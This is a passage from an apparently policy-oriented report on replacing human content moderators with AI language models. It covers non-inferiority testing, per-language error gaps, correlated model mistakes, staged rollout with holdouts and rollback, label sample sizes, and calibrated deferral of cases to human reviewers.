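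*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removed that requirement. The method takes three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label and measures how much the three now agree. It repeats this on many random resamples of the items. The model passes if the data show, at the 5% significance level, that the swap increases disagreement by less than 10%. The team tested 18 models on 20 datasets. With a standard prompt, 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset passed, and no model passed on a dataset of hate speech. Counting each model's best prompt raised the total to 95, although picking the best of several attempts overstates a model's performance. Newer and larger models did much better. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets with at least one prompt, and the small Llama 3.2 3B on 2 of 12.

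This test often needed only about 100 items. A sample that small will include few or no severe violations, so a platform needs many more items to test the model on those. The test also measures agreement rather than correctness, so it can miss a bias that the model shares with people. Its margin grows as human agreement falls. In simulations, a model that answered at random could pass when people's agreement was below 0.1, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only where agreement is at least 0.2. If reviewers agree less than that about a rule, the platform should clarify the rule before deciding whether people or AI should apply it.

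### How an average can hide harm to one language

Suppose a platform handles 100,000 cases in two languages, and its reviewers get 10% wrong in each.

| | Language A | Language B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 90,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Reviewers' mistakes | 9,000 (10%) | 1,000 (10%) | 10,000 (10%) |
| AI's mistakes | 7,200 (8%) | 1,500 (15%) | 8,700 (8.7%) |
| Change in mistakes | 20% fewer | 50% more | 13% fewer |

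The average error rate falls from 10% to 8.7%, the same 13% improvement that Meta reports for its models. The AI makes 1,800 fewer mistakes in language A and 500 more in language B. Judged only by the total, the switch is worth making, but it would benefit only users of language A and leave users of language B worse off. The platform could avoid this by switching in language A and keeping its reviewers in language B.

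To find the problem, the platform must run the non-inferiority test separately in each language, and a simple random sample may not contain enough cases from smaller languages. Of 1,000 cases drawn at random, only about 100 would be in language B. If only the AI was wrong in 10 of these and only the reviewers were wrong in 5, the interval for the difference would run from about −2.5 to +12.5 points, so the AI could be slightly better or far worse. With 2,000 cases from language B and the same error rates, the interval would narrow to between 3.3 and 6.7 points, showing that the AI is worse in that language. The platform should therefore draw extra cases from smaller languages and correct for this when it calculates the overall average.

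Sabadin and colleagues tested how well five open systems, from a keyword list to two recent multilingual models, separated hateful statements from similar-looking harmless ones in eleven languages. The systems did worse than individual native speakers in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language. The more capable systems did better in nine of the languages but stayed close to guessing in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters, so the gap between the best- and worst-served languages grew.

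They also found that a system can seem to treat a language well because it barely understands that language. A system that recognises almost no abuse in a language will flag very little, so it will make few wrongful removals. A platform that reports only wrongful removals would count that language as a success while leaving its speakers unprotected. The size of the gap between the best and worst of eleven scores also needs careful interpretation, because some difference will appear by chance even if a system serves every language equally well.

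The human process is also weak in many languages. *Think Outside the Data* (2025), based on interviews with 22 AI experts who work on languages such as Tamil, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic and Quechua, describes typically high rates of both wrongful removals and missed violations. Companies have wrongly removed Tamil news articles and repeatedly failed to act on ethnic hate speech in Swahili. An AI system might beat the existing process in such a language and still perform badly, which is another reason to set a minimum standard for each language.

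### Where language models go wrong

Many of the published studies tested models from 2024 and 2025, so the error rates they report are probably higher than those of the best current models. The studies are more useful as a guide to what a platform should test.

Reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use about themselves with pride or affection, are among the hardest cases. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested nine systems on 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had judged each post. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the systems' agreement with the majority judgment ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. Agreement was worst for a slur that Black communities have reclaimed, on which nearly every system did worse than chance. About 59% of the posts used the slur in a reclaimed sense, so a system that always answered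 "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only two systems did better, and only after the researchers added definitions to the prompt.

The same definitions improved some systems and made two others worse. Google's moderation model, ShieldGemma, improved most, but mainly because it became more lenient towards both reclaimed and hateful uses, which would let more real abuse through.

Satire and quotation cause similar problems. The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) lists sarcasm, humour and coded language among the known weaknesses of language models. The weakness depends heavily on the model. In Haman's test, Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, matched only 4% of the labels on the hardest sarcastic posts. The Oversight Board has had early, confidential access to Meta's new system and is asking the public for ways to test such systems.

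Models also tend to judge how harmful a post seems overall, even when the rule asks about something narrower. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, gave four models the same posts under three rules, covering offensive wording, harmful intent and practical instructions for causing harm. The models often flagged joking or quoted language that the first rule allowed. When the rules on intent and instructions called for different answers to the same post, the models often gave the same answer under both. On one set of public comments, Gemini 2.5 Pro was 92% accurate under the rule on intent but found only a quarter of the violations. Few comments broke that rule, so a model could miss most violations and still score well. The exact figures deserve some caution because the reference labels came from GPT-4.1's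 scores, which the team checked against human judgments on a sample.

Different models also disagree about the same posts. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, ran seven systems on more than 1.3 million artificial sentences about 125 groups. For identical hateful sentences about "woke people", the average score, from 0 to 1, was 0.94 on one system and 0.42 on another. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave scores of at least 0.85 to positive sentences containing slurs against Black people, while OpenAI's moderation tool gave them 0.14 or less. The systems may use their scales differently, so a gap in scores does not always mean a different decision. The test sentences were also built from templates, which makes them simpler than real posts. Hu's results count decisions, so differences in scale do not affect them. Llama 3.1 8B flagged 85% of harmless items, while OLMo-2-7B missed 54%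 of harmful ones. Switching models can therefore change which users are affected by mistakes, even if the policy stays the same.

The wording of the policy matters too, and Palla and colleagues found that even changing its punctuation affected the results. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that a written policy in a prompt is not stable enough without thorough testing. A platform that edits its prompt should therefore repeat the comparison, at least on a fixed set of difficult cases.

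### One model repeats its mistakes

An AI system and human reviewers with the same error rate can do very different harm, because the AI's mistakes can remove an entire conversation. Suppose 1,000 people share similar posts about breast cancer that the rules allow, and reviewers wrongly remove such posts 10% of the time. If the reviewers decide independently, they will remove about 100 posts and leave 900. An AI system that is wrong about 10% of the kinds of post it sees will probably treat all 1,000 alike. If it does, there is a 90% chance that it leaves every post up and a 10% chance that it removes them all. The expected number of mistakes is 100 in both cases.

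Repeated mistakes are also worse for individual users, because violations add up. If a rule disables an account after five violations and a user publishes ten such posts, the chance of five or more wrongful removals is about 1 in 600 with independent reviewers and 1 in 10 with the AI. Repeated mistakes also help people who want to evade the rules, since a phrase that gets past the model once will usually get past it again.

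A second opinion loses much of its value too. Two independent reviewers who are each wrong 10% of the time will both be wrong in 1% of cases, but a model that looks at the same post twice will usually give the same answer. When Chance and Chang ran each model three times, three of them produced almost identical explanations every time. The loss can be put into numbers. If the average correlation between the errors of N judges is ρ, their combined judgment is worth roughly that of

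N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent judges. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation of about 0.68 between copies of the same model on forecasting questions, which makes ten copies worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. As a group, the ten copies were slightly less accurate than a single copy working alone.

Using a second company's model to check the first may help less than one would hope. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Kim and colleagues found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. They also found that more accurate models had more errors in common. Some of this agreement may only reflect question difficulty.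 *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that if some questions are hard for everyone, models will fail together even without influencing one another or sharing a flaw. Moderation may also differ from forecasting, since Fasching and Lelkes found large disagreements between systems about hate speech. A platform that wants one model to check another should test both on its own cases and measure how often they get the same case wrong.

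Human reviewers are not fully independent either, because they attend the same training and follow the same guidance. An unclear rule can mislead all of them at once. But they differ in background, attention and judgment, so some of them will usually get a case right even when most get it wrong.

The consistency of a single model also has advantages. Two people who post the same thing get the same treatment, a basic part of fairness that thousands of reviewers cannot guarantee. Repeated mistakes are easier to notice than scattered ones, and engineers can correct them everywhere at once, whereas a company would have to retrain reviewers one by one. These advantages are smaller if the model reacts to details that should not matter, such as punctuation.

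Economic theory suggests that the advantages may not be enough. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises Kleinberg and Raghavan's 2021 result that a shared rule can look like the best choice to each organisation that adopts it and still leave society worse off than varied, less reliable human judgments would. The result shows only that this can happen. The outcome depends largely on whether anyone finds and corrects the shared mistakes.

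Correlated error also makes the test's usual confidence interval too narrow, because 10,000 cases that include hundreds of near-copies of one post contain less information than 10,000 different posts. Sabadin and colleagues dealt with this by treating all the sentences built from one template as a single unit when calculating their intervals. A platform can do the same with groups of similar posts. It should also have people examine every group in which the AI got every post wrong, because after launch the AI will probably make the same mistake for everyone who posts something similar.

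## Staged deployment: shadow runs, gradual expansion and rollback

An AI system can pass every test and still go wrong on live posts, because the tests missed something or other software has a fault. One example is the bug that more than doubled Meta's wrongful removals in late 2025. Meta said the bug lasted "a very brief period", but did not say how long, what it changed or whether it involved a language model. Earlier that year, Meta had blamed another bug for a rise in Instagram removals under its policy on dangerous organisations, Social Media Today reported.

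Staged deployment limits the harm a faulty system can do by giving it a small share of the work at first and expanding that share only while the results remain good. Suppose a platform wrongly removes a million posts a day, and a faulty new system doubles that rate for three days. The system would wrongly remove three million extra posts if it handled every case, but 30,000 if it handled 1% of them. Close monitoring is still necessary because quarterly statistics could obscure even the larger failure, which would raise the 90-day total by only about 3%.

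Software companies call the practice canarying, after the birds that miners carried to detect gas. Most of Google's service failures start with a release of new software or settings, according to Google's *Canarying Releases*. In *Canary analysis*, Davidovich and Chamley report that the navigation company Waze estimates canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents. Moderation will probably benefit more slowly, because somebody has to read a removed post to find out that it broke no rule, while monitoring software can count crashed servers within minutes.

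### From shadow run to permanent holdout

New drugs go through a similar sequence, which Farewell and Farewell (2016) describe in *Study design*: small studies to find a dose, an early test of whether the drug works, a comparison with standard treatment, and monitoring after the drug goes on sale. A workable sequence for moderation has five stages.

| Stage | Start when | Measure | Who can stop it | Step back when |
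|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow run | The AI has passed the comparison with reviewers | Errors and disagreements in each language and policy area | The engineers running it | Any group shows a systematic fault |
| Advice to reviewers | The shadow run has covered normal weekly traffic without an unexplained fault | Reviewers' accuracy and speed, with and without advice | Review managers | Advice makes reviewers less accurate |
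| Automatic action on a small random share | The AI's own decisions meet the agreed margin | Wrongful removals, missed violations and reversed appeals, for the AI and for reviewers | Any engineer on duty can pause it, and an independent safety team decides whether to resume | Errors cross a preset limit, or the AI makes a severe error of a listed type |
| Expansion by policy area and language | That group has passed at a small share and has enough people to label results | The same, plus the time taken to correct mistakes | The safety team, group by group | The group crosses its limit, or labelling falls behind |
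| Permanent holdout | The AI decides most cases in the group | The gap between the AI's error rate and the reviewers' | The safety team | The gap exceeds the margin |

Deployment starts with a shadow run, in which nobody acts on the AI's decisions. Google tests ordinary software in a similar way, by copying live requests to a new version and discarding its answers. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a shadow run of software that checks an AI agent's output for faults. On the first live run, a rule against repetitive text wrongly flagged a star-rating field that about ten sources shared. The false alarm would have recurred every day after launch. The developers fixed it that day, and the next 26 days passed without an alarm. Software that raises no alarms might also be missing every fault, so it mattered that the developers repeated their offline tests after the fix. A moderation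 team can likewise add known violations to the shadow run to check that the AI catches them.

Some faults cannot appear in a shadow run because the platform does not act on the AI's decisions. Users have no decisions to appeal and no reason to look for ways around the system. The AI's decisions are also not added to users' violation records, so the platform must keep a simulated record for each user to learn how many accounts the AI would disable.

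The share of items that software can confidently decide without a person measures savings. A model could raise that share by being confidently wrong, so an increase cannot justify moving to the next stage. *Self-Evolving LLMs via Continual Instruction Tuning* (2025) used this measure to compare a new model with the one that Tencent, a Chinese technology company, used for content review. The new model's share was 15.3% better on a video platform.

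At the advice stage, the AI recommends a decision and a reviewer makes it. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey, describes models that show reviewers the relevant clause of a policy so they don't have to search a long rulebook. Because people tend to accept a machine's recommendation, frequent agreement between reviewers and the AI is weak evidence that the AI is right. The platform should hide the advice in a random share of cases and have experts check the decisions made with and without it. Evidence that the AI is fit to act alone must still come from decisions it made without a reviewer's help.

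Next, the AI acts alone on a small random share of cases while reviewers decide the rest. The platform has to report the two sets separately. In Google's example, a faulty version fails 20% of requests but receives only 5% of traffic, so the overall failure rate rises by one percentage point, which staff could easily mistake for noise. Assigning whole accounts to the AI or to reviewers works better than assigning single posts, because it shows how the AI's mistakes build up on one person's record. The separation will never be perfect, because when the AI removes a post early, fewer people see it, reply to it or report it, which changes the reviewers' workload.

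Google also advises running a trial for at least as long as one unit of work takes. In moderation, a unit of work includes the appeal, so if appeals take two weeks, a three-day trial will end before any mistakes have been overturned.

*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) describes the metrics Spotify uses in its release process. Success metrics should improve, while guardrail metrics must not get worse by more than a set amount. Spotify also tests all of these for deterioration and uses quality metrics to check that the experiment itself is sound. For a moderation system, the success metric could be finding more threats, and the guardrail could be wrongful removals. A quality check would confirm that the AI received a random share of posts and not, say, mostly English ones.

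Averages can hide serious harm in a staged deployment. Netflix found that two versions of its software could have the same average delay before a film starts while one of them made some viewers wait far longer. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) therefore compares the whole distribution of delays. The same approach suits the time a platform takes to restore wrongly removed posts, because the average can be good even when some users wait three months.

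### How fast to expand

*Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019), from Uber, bases the pace of a rollout on a limit on harm, such as losing trips from no more than 1,000 users. At each step, the method gives the new feature to the largest share of users that keeps the risk of exceeding the limit acceptably low. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (2023) takes a similar approach. Both aim for an even split between the old and new versions, which gives the most precise comparison. Uber's algorithm stops there, so expanding from 50% to everyone is a separate decision.

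A simple version for moderation is

next share ≤ B / (N × u × t),

where B is the number of extra wrongful removals the platform will tolerate, N is the group's daily removals, u is the highest excess error rate that the data still allow, and t is the number of days needed to notice a fault and reverse it. Suppose B is 5,000, N is a million and t is five days. If the AI could still be four percentage points worse than reviewers, its share should be at most 2.5%. Once more data have cut that figure to one point, the share can rise to 10%. Detecting faults faster also allows a larger share, so money spent on monitoring pays for some of the speed it seems to cost.

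Google strongly advises against running several trials at once, because they can contaminate one another and staff lose track of what has changed. But running forty trials in a row would take far too long. A platform can run a few in parallel if they involve different languages and different users, and it can start with clear-cut rules for which it has plenty of reviewers.

A team with a deadline should not decide alone whether to continue the expansion. The analysis plan for a drug trial, *Proactive prophylaxis with azithromycin and hydroxychloroquine in hospitalized patients with COVID-19 (ProPAC-COVID)*, calls for an independent safety board to examine results halfway through and make recommendations. A platform's equivalent of this board would need access to the raw results and the authority to halt the expansion, and it should not report to managers whose targets depend on automating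 more work.

### Why some cases should stay with reviewers permanently

A holdout is a random share of cases, perhaps 1% or 2%, that stays on the old process after the rollout so that the platform can still compare the two processes when outside conditions change. Meta reports that nudity fell from 0.10–0.11% of Facebook views in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% by mid-2026, and credits language models. Over the same period, violent and graphic content rose by 0.05 percentage points on both Facebook and Instagram, which Meta attributes to real-world events. Both explanations are plausible, but a before-and-after comparison cannot confirm either. With a holdout, Meta could check whether enforcement by reviewers had followed the same trend. Changes in labelling can also distort before-and-after comparisons, as they did with Meta's prevalence figures in 2025.

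The people in a holdout may get worse decisions than everyone else, so the platform should regularly change who is in it. For threats to life, both the AI and a reviewer can examine the case, and the platform can act if either finds a danger. The platform can still compare the two if each records a decision before seeing the other's.

### Reversible penalties first

How much rollback helps depends on the penalty. The harm from a fault is roughly

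number of wrongful actions × (harm per day × days until reversal + lasting harm).

Finding the fault sooner reduces the number of wrongful actions and the days until they are reversed, but not the lasting harm from each one. That harm is close to zero for a hidden comment and large for a disabled shop account or a false report to the police.

A platform should therefore automate limits on a post's reach and removals of single posts first, then suspensions, and permanent bans last. By the time the AI can disable accounts, it will have a long record of decisions where mistakes were easier to correct. Violations that a system adds to users' records should not count towards a ban until the system has passed its trial, because otherwise the platform would be automating bans indirectly.

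Some penalties are reversible in principle but not in practice. Restoring a post about a polling station the day after the election is useless. If a platform hides a post without telling its author, the author can't appeal, and the mistake may last for months. Closing a report without removing the post can also cause irreversible harm if the post was a credible threat, so the AI should close reports of threats only after tests have shown that it rarely misses a credible one.

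### Repeated looks at the results

During a trial, staff will want to check the results every day, but an ordinary significance test allows for only one look. If the AI and the reviewers are equally accurate, one test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of falsely showing a difference. Five looks at the accumulating data raise that chance to 14.2%, as Farewell and Farewell explain. In *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing*, Zhou, Kroehl and colleagues (2023) simulated 10,000 experiments with 5,000 people in each arm, and about 26% produced a false alarm with 20 uncorrected looks. With unlimited looks, a false alarm is eventually certain, according to Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015) in *Always Valid Inference*.

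Checking results repeatedly can also give false reassurance. When Zhou and colleagues ended experiments as soon as the difference looked unremarkable, the chance of detecting a real difference fell from 80% to about 30%. A platform makes a similar mistake if it checks the AI's error rate every morning and expands the deployment the first time the rate is within the margin, because a system that is too inaccurate will pass by chance if it is checked often enough.

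One solution is to plan the looks in advance and require much stronger evidence at the early ones. A kidney treatment trial, *Comparison of two strategies for initiating renal replacement therapy*, planned three analyses. A result had to be significant at the 0.15% level in the first, 1.81% in the second and 4.37% in the last, which kept the overall chance of a false positive at 5%. The correction raised the number of patients needed from 546 to 560. In Zhou and colleagues' simulations, the same method with 20 looks required about 5–9% more data.

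Another solution allows staff to look whenever they like. Johari and colleagues calculate a running ratio, Λ, of how probable the data are if the two error rates differ, averaged over differences of various sizes, to how probable they are if the rates are equal. The test raises an alarm when

Λ ≥ 1/α.

With α at 5%, the ratio must reach 20. If nothing has changed, the chance of ever reaching that threshold is at most 5%, however often anyone checks. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) tested a method of this type on simulated survey data, checking after every ten respondents from 100 to 2,500. Ordinary tests produced far too many false positives, while the corrected method kept the false positive rate below 5%.

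Netflix adopted sequential tests after finding that its developers were rerunning tests designed to be run once. Lindon and colleagues also added a rule for ending a trial once any remaining difference is too small to matter. Without it, a trial of a good release might never finish.

Pausing a deployment requires less evidence than expanding it, because an unnecessary pause only delays the work by a few days, while an unjustified expansion can harm a great many people. A platform can reasonably pause on a suspicion, investigate, and still insist on a properly corrected test before it gives the AI more cases.

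### How many labels a safe rollout needs

Every one of these tests depends on people judging samples of the decisions again. Meta's precision on Facebook is about 91%, so take 9% as the usual share of removals that are wrong, and let p₁ be that share for reviewers and p₂ the share for the AI. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in a single test at the 5% level, each arm needs about

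n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

labelled removals. For a rise from 9% to 11%, that is about 3,500 in each arm. If the platform tests forty combinations of language and policy separately, it needs about 280,000 labels. At an assumed 300 labels a day, one person would need some 940 working days.

| Rise in wrongful removals | Labels in each arm | Labels for 40 groups | Reviewer-days |
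|---|---|---|---|
| From 9% to 10% | 13,500 | 1,080,000 | 3,600 |
| From 9% to 11% | 3,530 | 282,000 | 940 |
| From 9% to 13% | 960 | 77,000 | 255 |
| From 9% to 18% | 220 | 18,000 | 59 |

Large faults can be found with few labels. If a bug like Meta's doubled the number of wrongful removals while correct removals stayed the same, the wrongful share would rise from 9% to about 16.5%, and about 300 labels in each arm would probably be enough to detect it. Detecting a small deterioration takes many more labels, but on a platform that removes millions of posts, even a rise of two percentage points affects many people.

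The total of 940 reviewer-days is also optimistic. It assumes one label per post, whereas Pinterest uses at least two. Among forty groups in which nothing has changed, about two will show a significant difference by chance, and correcting for that more than doubles the number of labels needed. The total also covers only wrongful removals. Finding missed violations takes a separate sample of posts that are still up.

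With 50 people labelling full time, the 940 reviewer-days take almost four weeks. With ten people, they take about 19 weeks. A platform that expands faster than this assumes that the groups it has not yet checked will behave like those it has. The reviewers whose cases the AI has taken over are the obvious people to do the labelling, so a platform that dismisses them as soon as it deploys the AI loses its ability to check the AI when it most needs to. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* reports deep cuts to some moderation groups. If Meta cut its labelling staff as deeply, each round of checks would take two or three times as long.

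Small languages also have fewer removals to check, so testing takes longer. If a group has 2,000 removals a day and the AI handles 1% of them, it makes 20 a day, and collecting 3,500 takes about six months. Raising the AI's share to 10% shortens the wait to 18 days but exposes ten times as many users to an unproven system. Platforms already give the EU's languages unequal attention, according to Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati's *Ugennemsigtige rapporter peger på huller i techgiganters indholdsmoderation* (2026), a Danish government review of transparency reports from the eight largest social media platforms. Small languages, which need the most careful rollout, are therefore likely to have the fewest people available to check it.

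Meta faces the same shortage of samples when it estimates its total number of wrongful removals. Its *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains that the company measures precision separately for narrow groups of content, and uses the figure for a broader group when a narrow one has too few samples. This is sensible for estimating a total, but it has a serious weakness as a way to detect failures, because a small group in which the AI is failing can be given the broader group's good score.

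### Rollback without reviewers

Engineers can sometimes roll back software in seconds. Google describes keeping the old version running beside the new one so that staff only need to redirect traffic, which requires twice the computing resources. Returning to an earlier model can be just as quick, but rolling back does not help if that model has the same fault, or if the earlier process was a team of people who have left.

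Suppose a platform has 1,000 reviewers who each decide 300 cases a day. It dismisses 500 of them after an AI system takes over half the cases, about the share that Hutchinson (2026) reports for Meta in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*. If the platform then finds a serious fault in the AI, 150,000 cases a day return to reviewers who are already fully occupied. Liu and colleagues put the training of Meta's expert labellers at about two months. If replacements took that long to train, the backlog would reach nine million cases, so managers would be strongly tempted to leave the faulty AI running.

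A reserve of 100 reviewers could take back 30,000 cases a day, a fifth of what the AI handles. That is too few for a complete rollback but enough for a fault in one language or policy, provided the reserve includes people who know that language and policy. The rest of the time, these reviewers could decide the holdout cases and label samples, which would keep their skills current and is necessary anyway. The platform should also rehearse a rollback occasionally, because an untested plan may depend on software that nobody has maintained or a contractor that is no longer available.

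A rollback redirects future cases but doesn't undo the harm the faulty version has already caused. The platform also has to find every decision that version made, restore wrongly removed posts, delete the resulting violations from users' records and reconsider any bans based on them. It can do this only if it has recorded which model, prompt and policy produced each decision.

Faults can last a long time if nobody can trace them. The Star's *Internal bug promoted problematic content on Facebook* (2022) summarised a report by The Verge that a bug promoting misleading posts in Facebook users' feeds took six months to fix. Facebook replied that the report greatly overstated the bug and that the bug had no meaningful long-term effect on problematic content.

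### New models, prompts and policies

Evidence from a staged rollout applies only to the combination of model, prompt and policy that was tested. If a platform changes any of them, its system is partly untested. *AURA* (2026), which describes AI agents that diagnose faults in recommendation software, gives a practical example. The agents' developers keep every version of their prompts so they can revert to an earlier one, and they test the prompts against past results before upgrading the underlying model.

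The amount of testing can depend on the change:

- For a small edit to the prompt, a fixed set of difficult cases and a short shadow run may be enough.
- A new policy changes some of the right answers, so experts have to label those cases again before any test means much.
- A new model can make different mistakes even if its average accuracy is higher, so it should go through all the stages. Meta's switch from Gemini to Muse Spark was a change of this type.

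*Case as Judge* notes that language models' judgments can shift with the format and length of the input and with where the relevant information appears in it. Adding a post's comments to the prompt for context therefore changes the moderation system, which is easy to overlook because the model and the policy stay the same. Platforms that rent a model from another company also need advance notice of updates, and continued access to the old version so that they can roll back.

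Requalifying a model draws on the same limited supply of human labels as the original rollout. If a full round takes four weeks and the platform changes models every three weeks, it will never finish checking one model before the next arrives. The platform must hire more labelers, change models less often or accept that it can detect only large faults.

### The cost of going slowly

Delaying expansion also does harm. Suppose reviewers catch 1,000 posts a day that break a rule and the AI would catch twice as many, as in Meta's early test on adult sexual solicitation. If the AI handles only 5% of cases for 20 days, 19,000 posts stay up that it would have removed at full deployment. Reviewers also keep making wrongful removals that the AI would have avoided.

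Medical trials address this objection with a stopping rule. Farewell and Farewell write that if interim results show one treatment to be superior, researchers must stop the trial so that every patient can have it. Moderation trials should have the same rule, and a sequential test detects a very large improvement or a very large fault after relatively few labels. Meta's solicitation system could probably have moved through the stages in weeks if its live results matched the early ones. A model that is barely better than reviewers would take much longer, but each day of delay would also do less harm.

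Staff can still act on what the AI finds during a shadow run. If the AI flags a suicide threat that no reviewer has seen, the platform can record its decision for the test and send the post to a person immediately.

The other drawback is that reviewers keep seeing disturbing material while the trial runs. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes the journalist Charles Arthur on the dilemma that people object both when moderation traumatises workers and when AI replaces them. Labelling adds to the exposure because someone has to view the sampled posts. Platforms can reduce this exposure by starting with graphic material that clearly breaks the rules, where the AI is likely to pass quickly.

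Platforms sometimes have no time for stages, as in 2020, when they sent reviewers home because of the pandemic and had to automate at short notice. Even then, a platform can limit the AI to reversible penalties, have the remaining reviewers decide a small holdout of cases, and set a date on which the emergency arrangement ends unless the AI has passed its tests.

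## Deciding which cases still go to a person

An AI system that handles most of the queue still needs a rule for passing some cases to reviewers, a step that engineers call deferral. The usual rule is to pass on a case when the expected harm of a mistake is greater than the cost of a review. This works well only if the system's probability estimates are accurate and there are enough reviewers, and a platform can't count on either.

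### The expected-cost rule

The rule goes back to Chow, an IBM researcher. In Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), a pattern-recognition machine may decline to classify an item. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* explains that declining carries a fixed penalty, and that the machine should decline whenever its expected loss from answering is higher than that penalty.

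In moderation, declining means sending the post to a person. Let p be the probability that the post breaks a rule. The platform compares three costs and chooses the smallest:

- Removing the post costs (1 − p) × the harm of a wrongful removal.
- Leaving it up costs p × the harm of a missed violation.
- Sending it to a person costs the price of a review.

Suppose a wrongful removal does 20 units of harm, a missed violation does 10, and a review counts as 1. If the probability p that a post breaks the rules is 0.5, the expected harm is 10 for removal, 5 for leaving it up and 1 for a review, so the post goes to a person. Removal is best once p reaches 0.95, because its expected harm is then (1 − 0.95) × 20 = 1, the same as for a review. Leaving the post up is best when p is 0.10 or less, and everything in between goes to a reviewer. Without reviewers, the platform would remove every post with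 a p above about 0.67.

This example assumes that reviewers are always right. If they got 10% of cases wrong, the harm from their mistakes would add to the cost of each review, and the middle band would narrow to about 0.27 to 0.89. Fewer cases are worth sending to reviewers when they make more mistakes on the cases they receive.

### Learning when a person does better

Chow's rule treats every review as equally useful, but reviewers are better at some kinds of post than others. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train a model on people's past answers as well as the correct ones. If only accuracy matters, the best policy is to send a case to a person when the person is more likely to be right than the model. A model that is 70% sure should keep a case that people get right 60% of the time, while one that is 90% sure should send a person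 a case that people get right 97% of the time.

Their method adds "pass to a person" to the answers the model can give, and training favours that answer on cases the person got right. The model can then concentrate on cases that people find hard. In a test with 2,000 training images and a simulated expert, the model and the expert together reached 70.12% accuracy, compared with 62.33% for a method that estimated the confidence of each separately.

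Deferral can also make a system less fair. Mozannar and Sontag tested it on 24,783 tweets, again with simulated experts. The classifier alone wrongly flagged tweets in African American English more often than other tweets, with a gap of 0.226 between the two false positive rates. The expert was about equally accurate on both groups, but deferring by comparing confidence widened the gap to 0.449. Their proposed method was not significantly fairer. With an expert who made more mistakes on the other tweets, the gap shrank to 0.151. A platform has to measure errors for each group in the combined process, because testing the model and the reviewers separately will not reveal these effects.

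### How overconfidence shrinks the middle band

The expected-cost rule requires calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 80% of the posts that score 0.8 should break a content rule. All six general-purpose models that Hu tested were overconfident. Hu corrected each model by dividing its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), by a single number called a temperature. The temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, where 1 would mean that the model was already calibrated.

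If the correction were exact, an overconfident model with thresholds of 0.10 and 0.95 would handle posts as follows, depending on their true probability of breaking a rule.

| Temperature the model needs | Leaves the post up | Sends it to a person | Removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (calibrated) | Up to 0.10 | 0.10 to 0.95 | From 0.95 |
| 2.7 | Up to 0.31 | 0.31 to 0.75 | From 0.75 |
| 9.0 | Up to 0.44 | 0.44 to 0.58 | From 0.58 |

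In the last row, the system removes some posts that have a 42% chance of being harmless. The platform has not changed its thresholds, and managers may mistake the shorter review queue for a gain in efficiency.

Correcting the temperature takes little computation and reduced Hu's measure of calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, but the correction has to be fitted to cases like those in the live queue. Suppose a platform calibrates its model on a test set in which half the posts break a rule, then uses it on a queue in which only a tenth do. If nothing else differs, a post that scores 0.95 has only a 68% chance of breaking a rule.

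The correction also leaves the ranking of cases by confidence unchanged, so it cannot help a model that is as confident about its mistakes as about its correct decisions. Hu set aside the half of the cases on which each model was least confident, as if for human review. The error rate on the remaining half was 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B, down from 13.6% on all cases. For OLMo-2-7B it was still 24.7%, although that model had one of the lowest calibration errors.

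Hu's six models are fairly small and old. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, on general questions. On average, the models were 88% confident and 79% correct. They were most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones. When they had to guess a person's age at death to within a year, they put their chance of success at 34.2%, when it was actually 9.6%. If the same pattern holds in moderation, models will decide too many borderline posts alone and send reviewers too many easy ones.

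The evidence is mixed on whether reasoning makes a model's confidence more reliable. On the age-at-death questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.037 for models sold as reasoning models and 0.150 for the others. But *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) found that asking models to reason step by step about moderation cases raised their confidence and made it less reliable. The two studies used different models, tasks and measures of confidence, so a platform should check calibration with its own model, prompt and policy.

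### Other ways to predict mistakes

A platform can measure a model's confidence by the probability the model assigns to its answer, or by asking the model to state its confidence as a number. Hu found that the stated number was better calibrated, but the probability was better at separating correct decisions from mistakes. It worked less well to ask a model the same question five times and count how often its answers agreed, probably because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. Comparing answers from different models has a similar weakness, because they often make the same mistakes, as Kim and colleagues found.

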